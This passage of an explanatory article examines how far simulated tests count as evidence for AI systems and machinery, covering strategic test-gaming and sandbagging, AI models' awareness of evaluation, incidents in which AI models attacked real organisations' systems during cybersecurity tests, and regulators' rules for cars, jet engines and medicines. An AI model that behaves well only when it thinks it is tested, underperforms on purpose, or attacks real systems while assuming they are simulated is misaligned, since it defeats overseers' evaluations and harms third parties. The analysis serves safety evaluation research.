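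The first applications will be in cybersecurity, for which ARIA's *Funding opportunities* lists a £20 million call. Dalrymple's leading idea in 2025 was a verified firewall to protect the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control. There is good evidence that this kind of verification works. Ammann cites an earlier DARPA programme in which verified software components withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, including a crewed helicopter. As with the Mars lander, the proofs covered only the software and did not extend to the flight itself.

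Dalrymple says that the programme needs to make an impact sooner, because he now expects AI to change society earlier, and that feedback comes much faster in information technology. The new focus also avoids much of the critics' objection, because a firewall's environment is mostly data whose format engineers can define exactly. In May 2026, Ammann still described the toolkit and the demonstrations as goals, and she had not decided whether to open another call for applications in 2027. The programme still plans to work on physical systems later, including a main controller with a monitor and a backup.

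## Does a simulated test still count if the AI may know it is simulated?

The statistical methods described earlier assume that a system responds to simulated inputs as it would to identical real ones. This is a safe assumption for a flight controller, which turns speeds and angles into movements of the control surfaces without estimating whether it is flying or being tested.

A general-purpose language model asked to design a pump or manage a fleet of delivery vans may identify the task as a test and act differently as a result, because its training text includes material about testing AI systems. Such models are also starting to operate equipment. A notice accompanying Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) announces a preview of a standard that would let AI agents operate physical devices safely, starting with research laboratories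 and manufacturers.

Even a narrow system can behave differently in tests if its makers program it to. Volkswagen, for example, programmed diesel cars to detect emissions tests and pollute less during them.

### When a pass carries no information

*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) includes the Volkswagen case and works out how much a clean test record proves about an AI that might be strategic. In its main example, a company runs a coding assistant on 1,000 tests and then uses it 10,000 times. Before testing, the company thinks there is a 50% chance that the assistant is *misaligned*, meaning here that it would prefer to write code with security holes.

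If a misaligned assistant did this at random in 1% of all tasks, it would pass every test with a probability of 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. A clean record would then be excellent evidence. But suppose that the assistant reasons strategically, can tell tests from real use, and cares only about what happens in real use. A misaligned assistant then passes every test, just as an aligned one does. By Bayes' rule,

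odds after the tests = odds before × P(pass if misaligned) / P(pass if aligned).

Both probabilities are 1, so the odds stay at 50:50 however many tests the assistant passes, and the company learns nothing about how it will behave in use.

Kovařík and colleagues make an exception for lower bounds on ability. A model that designs a working pump in a test can design one, whatever it believed about the situation. A failure doesn't show that it can't, because it may have underperformed on purpose, which researchers call *sandbagging*. Tests therefore remain useful for ruling out incompetence, which is a large part of the worry when an AI designs machinery.

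Testing also regains much of its value if the AI can't tell tests from use. In the simplest version of the example, a misaligned assistant gains only from the security holes it introduces in use, so its best policy is to misbehave in each task with the probability p that maximises

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰ · p,

which is 1/1,001. The tests then catch it about 63% of the time. The other 37% of the time it goes into use and introduces about ten security holes in 10,000 tasks. With ten times as many tests, it would still escape 37% of the time but would introduce only about one. In this model, extra tests limit the damage but don't make detection more likely. Ten flawed pieces of code may be tolerable, but ten deliberately dangerous commands to a fleet of vans would not be.

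In another version, some real tasks contain something that no test could contain, so adding tests may not help at all. This version matters for physical systems because every practical simulator differs from reality somewhere. An error too small to affect the measured stopping distance could still matter if the AI could use it to tell that the road was simulated.

Kovařík and colleagues describe these as toy models and warn against treating results about a model as results about reality. They also discuss the view that testers will always be able to make tests realistic enough, and the view that testing a superintelligent AI would only create a false sense of safety. They consider the evidence on both inconclusive.

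### How close are current models to this case?

Recent models can often tell when they are being tested, and this can affect their behaviour. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified tests 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports that covert misbehaviour became more common when researchers reduced a model's awareness of being tested, and less common when they increased it.

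There is much less evidence that any current model has goals that concern only what happens in real use. The result about uninformative tests is therefore a limiting case. If a model only partly meets the result's conditions, passing a simulated test is still some evidence, but nobody knows how much to discount it.

Testers could estimate how much to discount a simulated test by measuring how much awareness of being tested changes the AI's behaviour. If a model behaved the same way whether or not it believed it was being tested, its ability to recognise tests would not weaken the evidence. An internal audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, linked awareness of being tested to a concrete choice by the model in 43% of transcripts. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether this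 awareness made behaviour better or worse, or by how much.

### Matching the data, not the world

*Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (2024), by Kovařík, Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer, points out that an AI perceives its surroundings only through a stream of bits. In principle, then, a test that supplies the same stream as the real world would be indistinguishable from it to the AI, even if the test doesn't reproduce the whole world.

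In the paper's easy case, a program receives a short list of numbers and returns the size of a donation. The paper expresses confidence that no program could tell the real run from a simulated one if the computer has no security flaws. In the hard case, the AI makes the donation from its owner's online bank account, so the tester would need a convincing replica of the bank's systems. The paper calls it plausible that simulation gets sharply harder as the AI interacts more with the world.

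In a short text task, the AI's input may be a 1,000-word request, about six kilobytes, which a tester can copy exactly. A car with eight two-megapixel cameras, each taking 30 pictures a second, receives about 1.4 gigabytes of raw image data a second. A tester could record that much data, but the recording wouldn't change when the AI steered. To reproduce the input exactly, a simulator would have to model the physics of everything that affects the cameras exactly.

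Flaws are also more likely to appear in a longer task. Suppose each minute of a simulated drive has a 1% chance of containing something noticeably false. A ten-minute drive would be free of such flaws about 90% of the time, but a ten-hour drive only about 0.2% of the time.

Design work is easier to test realistically. A model designing a pump receives a specification and results from a flow simulator, and a test can supply exactly the same inputs. The pump then goes through physical tests, and being tested can't make it perform better. However, those tests cover only the faults that engineers look for, so they are weaker evidence about a model that deliberately designs the pump to fail than about one that makes unintentional mistakes.

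Developers can also restrict what the AI receives in real use, an option that Kovařík and colleagues mention. An AI fleet manager that receives only a table of van positions and delivery requests is far easier to test realistically than one that watches live video.

### Real systems mistaken for a simulation

An AI can also make the opposite mistake and treat the real world as a simulation. In 2026, Anthropic found four incidents in which its models broke into outside organisations' computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected.

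Anthropic's first account, in July, covered three of the incidents. Anthropic described them as closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, and suggested that the models had, "arguably reasonably", mistaken real systems for simulated ones. In September, it revised this view and concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way, discounting signs that the systems were real, and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no sign that the models had goals beyond the assigned task or tried to evade oversight.

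The strongest evidence of bias concerns Claude Mythos 5, which published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed. When researchers later showed fresh copies of the model pieces of evidence from that run, one at a time, the copies judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system. During the run, the model had clearly identified such signs in only about 1% of its steps.

The mistakes differed between incidents. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise. An internal research model first decided that it was on a replica of the entire internet, then realised that its target was real and stopped. When Anthropic re-ran the model from around that point, it usually carried on, so it may have stopped the first time by luck.

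Anthropic suggests that models may assume they are in a simulation whenever they are unsure, possibly because they do much of their training in simulated environments. If so, a model that learned to manage vans in a simulator might dismiss a real fault report as part of an exercise. Mixed-reality tests would need particular care because they put a real car among obstacles that may be virtual.

### Does misbehaviour in a simulation count?

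Anthropic then recreated similar situations in simulation. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The two newer models did so only after stating that the environment was simulated, which was true, so their misbehaviour could be a false alarm. But Mythos 5 had stated the same belief while it was attacking real systems, so a model saying that its environment is simulated isn't enough to dismiss the result.

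The UK's AISI reached a similar conclusion after a separate incident with Mythos 5, in which testers had deliberately allowed internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), 9 of the 43 runs included unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, studied simulated versions of the test. The model often gave invalid reasons for believing the people it targeted were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models and advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

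Good behaviour is harder to interpret. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models did better because of improved training or because they were aware of being tested. According to Hobbhahn, awareness of a test makes models misbehave less often, but in Anthropic's recreations, believing that their surroundings were fake seemed to make them misbehave more often. The effects may differ because a model that knows it is being tested may expect someone to judge its conduct, while one that thinks its surroundings are fake may conclude that nobody will get hurt. Testers therefore can't correct every result by the same factor, or even in the same direction.

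### Replaying past use

Building a test from records of real use can make it realistic. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes this method for chatbots. OpenAI takes a random sample of past conversations, removes the old model's last reply, and has a new model write a replacement. Automated graders count how often the new replies contain various kinds of misbehaviour, and OpenAI uses these counts to forecast the new model's behaviour. After release, the same graders check the forecast against real conversations.

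*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, used about 1.3 million conversations, and its median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5. The worst forecast for one model, GPT-5.4, was wrong by a factor of 21. The model was forecast to use a web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies, and the real figure was 35.2. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the test set-up and the live service. Without those differences, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Even for chatbots, an imperfect copy of the live service can cause more error than changes in what people ask.

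The simulated conversations were hard to recognise as tests. When asked to classify conversations, GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1% of the simulated ones as tests, compared with 5.4% of real ones and at least 98.9% of those from traditional test suites.

Coding agents are harder to simulate because they read files, run programs and contact other services. OpenAI had a second language model imitate the responses of these tools, then asked a third to pick the real run from a pair of one real and one simulated run. At first, the judge mistook the simulated run for the real one 11.6% of the time. The figure rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% that guessing would give, once the imitator had the original run, a copy of the code from that time, examples of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. The simulated runs fooled this judge, but a more capable model might still notice a difference.

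The method can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages, and a dangerous fault in an aircraft must be far rarer than that. It also needs a record of past use, though for text a tester can use someone else's. In a companion post, OpenAI reports surprisingly accurate forecasts from public chat logs two to three years old, presumably because people still ask for much the same things.

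A new engine has no such record, because nobody has run it. Logs from an older engine show how that engine vibrated, heated up and responded to commands, but the new one may behave differently. A past conversation contains everything a chatbot needs to write its next reply, and a grader can judge that reply immediately. But an AI controlling the engine would need new sensor readings after every command, and those would have to come from a simulator that nobody has yet checked against the finished engine.

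New software for an existing fleet is an intermediate case, because its developer can start each test from a recorded situation but has to simulate what follows. Williams and colleagues also caution that their results don't show how accurate the forecasts would remain if a model suddenly gained new powers. Giving a language model control of vehicles for the first time would be such a change.

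## What do regulators accept as evidence from simulation?

Regulators of cars, aircraft engines and medicines all accept some evidence from simulation, but mostly for cases similar to ones already tested physically. A carmaker can submit thousands of simulated drives if it also shows that the simulator matches real tests, but the maker of a new jet engine still has to blow a blade off a running engine.

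### The UN rules for automated driving

The UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first global rules for self-driving vehicles on 24 June 2026, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). The rules have two versions, based on the same technical requirements. *UN Regulation No. 185* (R185) falls under a 1958 treaty whose members, such as the EU, Japan and South Korea, recognise each other's approvals. *Global Technical Regulation No. 26* (GTR 26) falls under a 1998 treaty that also includes the United States, China and Canada. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes GTR 26 as a non-binding template for national laws. Both versions cover systems that do all the driving under stated conditions, even if a human has to take over when those conditions end.

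The treaty notification from the United Nations (2026) gives member countries six months from 30 July 2026 to object to R185. Unless more than a fifth of them object, R185 will enter into force at the end of that period, around 30 January 2027. The Straits Times also gave January 2027, but UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported that R185 was expected to take effect within about a month. GTR 26 needed only the June vote, but it has no effect in a country until that country puts it into national law.

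Traditional vehicle rules often prescribe a test and a pass mark, such as a maximum stopping distance. The new rules rely mainly on a *safety case*, in which the manufacturer makes claims about the vehicle's safety and supports them with arguments and evidence. The manufacturer has to show that the system drives at least as safely as a competent and careful human. Auditors also examine the company's procedures for managing safety.

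UNECE's R185 requires evidence from simulation, test tracks and real roads. Foretellix, which sells testing software, quotes the main provisions in *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage*. Assessors check whether the "combined coverage of the testing results from all pillars" supports the manufacturer's claims, so simulation can cover situations too dangerous or rare to test on a road. The tests have to include normal driving, near-crashes and faults such as a failed sensor. The quoted provisions set no numerical target for coverage. The manufacturer chooses its own measure and target, and the assessor judges whether the coverage is reasonable. Foretellix adds that miles driven don't count as evidence, but this is a stronger claim than the quoted passages support, and road tests are one of the three required sources.

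Manufacturers also have to show that their simulators are credible. GlobalAutoRegs, an online index of UN vehicle documents, summarises a proposed amendment to GTR 26 in *ADS* (2026). The amendment, proposed two weeks before the vote, would require manufacturers to document what each simulator covers and its limits. Authorities can run their own confirmatory tests. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the European Commission proposed guidance that would allow these tests to be virtual too, if they stay within the simulator's capabilities. Earlier UN rules on emergency braking, lane keeping and driver assistance accept virtual tests. *A Deployed Hybrid Vehicle-in-the-Loop Platform for Validating Cooperative Perception* (2026) notes that they do so only if the manufacturer validates the results against physical tests at the same facility.

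Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* reports that an approved system can't modify itself by learning in real time. Otherwise, the system on the road could soon differ from the one that was tested.

After release, manufacturers have to monitor their vehicles, record safety data and report serious incidents. This could expose faults that testing missed, such as the one that let Waymo's cars pass stopped school buses.

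### Is the simulator good enough for braking in rain?

The first internationally agreed method for judging whether a driving simulator is trustworthy appeared in November 2026, according to Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published*. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) issued it as ISO/PAS 34506:2026. ISO can publish a PAS, or publicly available specification, faster than a full standard but has to review it later. ISO/PAS 34506 qualifies a simulator at three levels: its performance, how its makers developed it, and how testers use it. A manufacturer can include the result in an application under R185 but still has to meet the regulation's own requirements.

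The three levels matter because a simulator can do well on one and badly on another. For example, its results may match every track test, but if its developers keep no record of changes, nobody can tell whether the current version would still match.

The EU's law on fully automated vehicles, published on EUR-Lex, breaks credibility down further. Since 2022, it has set criteria for virtual testing that cover what the simulator can do, how accurate it is, whether its calculations are correct, whether its users are competent, and whether it suits the purpose.

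Suppose a manufacturer claims that its car can stop before hitting a pedestrian standing in its lane when driving at up to 60 km/h in moderate rain. The engineers first make the claim precise, for example by limiting it to rain of up to 10 millimetres an hour, roads without deep puddles and tyres with at least 3 millimetres of tread. Next, they identify what could make the simulated result wrong. Rain matters mainly because it reduces tyre grip and the distance at which the sensors detect the pedestrian, so these two effects need the closest checks. The buildings' colour probably doesn't matter, but the engineers should confirm that.

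Next they verify the program, for instance by halving its time step and checking that the stopping distance hardly changes. To validate it, they wet a test track, drive the real car towards a dummy 60 times and repeat each run in the simulator. Suppose the simulator overestimates the detection distance by at most 4 metres and underestimates the stopping distance by at most 2 metres. The real car could then have up to 6 metres less to spare than the simulated one, so a simulated run that stops less than 6 metres short of the dummy can't count as a pass.

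In the table, the simulated car detects the pedestrian at 36 metres, takes half a second to start braking, and has a friction coefficient of μ = 0.5 on the wet road.

| Speed | Simulated stopping distance | Distance to spare | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h | 26.6 m | 9.4 m | accept the simulated pass |
| 55 km/h | 31.4 m | 4.6 m | test on the track |
| 60 km/h | 36.6 m | −0.6 m | improve the car or lower its speed limit in rain |

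The manufacturer can therefore use the simulation to claim 50 km/h, but not 60. Even the 50 km/h claim is uncertain, because with only 60 matched runs, each of the two errors could still exceed its observed maximum in up to 5% of cases. Track sprinklers may also produce different drops and spray from natural rain, so the engineers need some drives in real rain. The assessment should list what it leaves out, such as worn tyres, night driving and the spray behind a lorry. If the simulated camera changes, the engineers have to repeat the detection comparison, but the grip measurements remain valid.

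This kind of assessment works best for a simulator whose parts engineers can check separately. It's less clear how to apply it to a learned world model, in which one network generates the rain, the road and the pedestrian together. Daniel Quirke of Wayve, a self-driving company that contributed to the ISO document, told Highways News he hopes the document will develop to cover the latest simulation methods.

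### Engines that manufacturers have to break

The United States and Europe have similar certification rules for jet engines, which require manufacturers to put real engines through severe tests. In one of these, the blade-loss test, engineers typically use an explosive charge to release a fan blade at full speed. The casing has to contain the debris, the engine must not catch fire, and its mounts have to hold. Under the US rule, the engine then has to keep running for at least 15 seconds unless the damage shuts it down.

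In the bird test, engineers fire birds into a running engine. After taking in a flock of medium-sized birds, the engine has to keep producing at least 75% of its thrust. After taking in a single large bird, which weighs 3.65 kilograms for the biggest engines, it only has to fail safely. In the 150-hour endurance test, the engine runs at or near its limits for much of the time, and engineers then take it apart to look for damage.

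The US blade-loss rule requires two tests, one with the most critical fan or compressor blade and one with the most critical turbine blade, but the manufacturer may use analysis instead of whichever test causes less imbalance. The analysis must draw on rig tests, component tests or service experience, and the manufacturer must show that it is equivalent to the test. The manufacturer can also skip the large-bird test by showing that the blade-loss test was more severe, but that replaces one physical test with another. Regulators can accept more analysis for a modified version of a certified engine, because engineers can check their calculations against the original engine's tests.

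Calculation plays a larger role for slow damage, since no manufacturer can run an engine for twenty years before selling it. Engineers calculate how many flights a disc can safely make and support the calculation with tests of materials and parts. Airlines must replace the disc before it exceeds that limit. But a limit calculated for clean metal is too long for a disc with a hidden flaw, as with Pratt & Whitney's contaminated discs.

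### Certification by analysis

In aviation, *certification by analysis* means using a validated calculation instead of a physical test to show that a design meets the rules. The US rule for airliner structure allows this only for structures "for which experience has shown this method to be reliable". Otherwise, the manufacturer has to test the structure under load.

Aircraft seats are an established example. Under guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, a manufacturer can crash-test a seat with a dummy in it, check a computer model against the results, and use the model to certify similar seats.

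Software that contains machine learning is harder to certify because the usual standard for aircraft software requires engineers to trace the code back to written requirements, and nobody can do this for the individual weights of a neural network. In 2024, the FAA published a roadmap that distinguishes AI that finishes learning before use from AI that keeps learning during use. The agency plans to start with lower-risk uses. EASA, the European regulator, issued guidance that year for AI that assists people or works alongside them, and proposed more detailed specifications in November 2025. At that time, neither agency had a general procedure for approving a neural network as the sole controller of a critical function in an airliner.

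An AI-designed engine part avoids this problem because the finished part contains no AI. It has to pass the same tests as a part designed by a person.

### Medicines

Before selling a designed protein as a medicine, a developer has to show in the laboratory that it is pure, stable and active, provide evidence that it is safe enough to give to people, and then test it in human trials. Until recently, the safety evidence nearly always included animal studies. A US law passed in December 2022 removed the explicit requirement for them and listed cell tests and computer models among the alternatives. In April 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) announced a plan to phase out many animal tests for antibodies. Models can sometimes replace a human trial too, but mainly for medicines that many people have already taken. In 2018, for example, the FDA approved a four-week dosing schedule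 for the cancer antibody nivolumab, largely on the basis of drug levels simulated using data from patients who had received it on other schedules. No such data exist for a newly designed protein, so its developer has to start with human trials at low doses.

### Why unfamiliar designs gain least

In all these fields, a simulation can replace a test when earlier tests have shown that it works for similar cases. This puts the most original AI designs at a disadvantage. If an AI slightly reshapes a blade in a certified engine, the manufacturer can check its calculations against the original blade-loss test. If the AI proposes a hollow blade with an internal lattice, printed in a new alloy, there may be no earlier test similar enough to use for comparison.

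Simulation can still save money on a novel design before the official tests. If a design has a 50% chance of passing an expensive test, the manufacturer needs two attempts on average, assuming that each attempt has the same chance. If simulation raises that chance to 90%, the average falls to 1.1. Each physical test also provides data for judging the next design of the same kind, so lattice blades may no longer be novel after a few engines.

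### Too slow, or too trusting?

One objection is that the rules take too long to write. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) says GTR 26 took roughly ten years to finalise, during which driving software changed almost completely. In October 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs, Japan proposed a first discussion of the problems raised by end-to-end driving systems, whose decisions are hard to reproduce and whose crashes are hard to explain. The working group has until January 2029 to propose amendments. Even the official guidance on interpreting the current rules is not due for adoption until March 2027, after R185 is expected to enter into force.

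Industry groups also worry about cost, and warned in September that one proposed change could force companies to have the same management system approved two or three times. Defenders of the UN rules can answer that mutual recognition removes other duplication, since a manufacturer with an approval in one country doesn't have to repeat the process in the next. The safety-case approach also reduces delay because the rules don't prescribe exact tests, so a developer can use a better simulator without waiting for an amendment.

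The opposite objection to that flexibility is that regulators trust developers too much. The manufacturer writes the safety case, builds the simulator and chooses most of the scenarios. Consumer Reports (2026), a US consumer organisation, warned that safety cases could become "unreviewed self-attestations" and called for independent assessment. The concern is most serious in the United States, where carmakers certify their own vehicles and the regulator mostly steps in after a problem appears. Under R185, an authority must review the safety case before it grants approval, and can run tests itself. But according to GlobalAutoRegs, the United Kingdom has pointed out that some of R185's requirements have no corresponding instructions for assessing them.

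China plans to give manufacturers less freedom to choose their own tests. Its draft national standard adds uniform test scenarios to simulation, track and road tests, according to Beijing Daily (2026). Uniform scenarios make cars easier to compare, but developers can tune their software to pass them, as Volkswagen did with emissions tests. An authority could guard against this by adding scenarios the developer hasn't seen.

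Boeing's 737 MAX shows how simulator evidence from a manufacturer can mislead. The aircraft had software called MCAS that could push its nose down. To check whether pilots could cope if MCAS activated by mistake, Boeing reproduced the unwanted nose-down movement in a simulator. According to the NTSB, the US accident investigator, Boeing did not simulate the faulty sensor reading that could cause the movement, so the pilots in those tests didn't face the alarms that the same fault would set off. The FAA certified the aircraft in 2017, and two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. The NTSB recommended that manufacturers account for all the alarms a fault can cause when they assess how pilots will respond.
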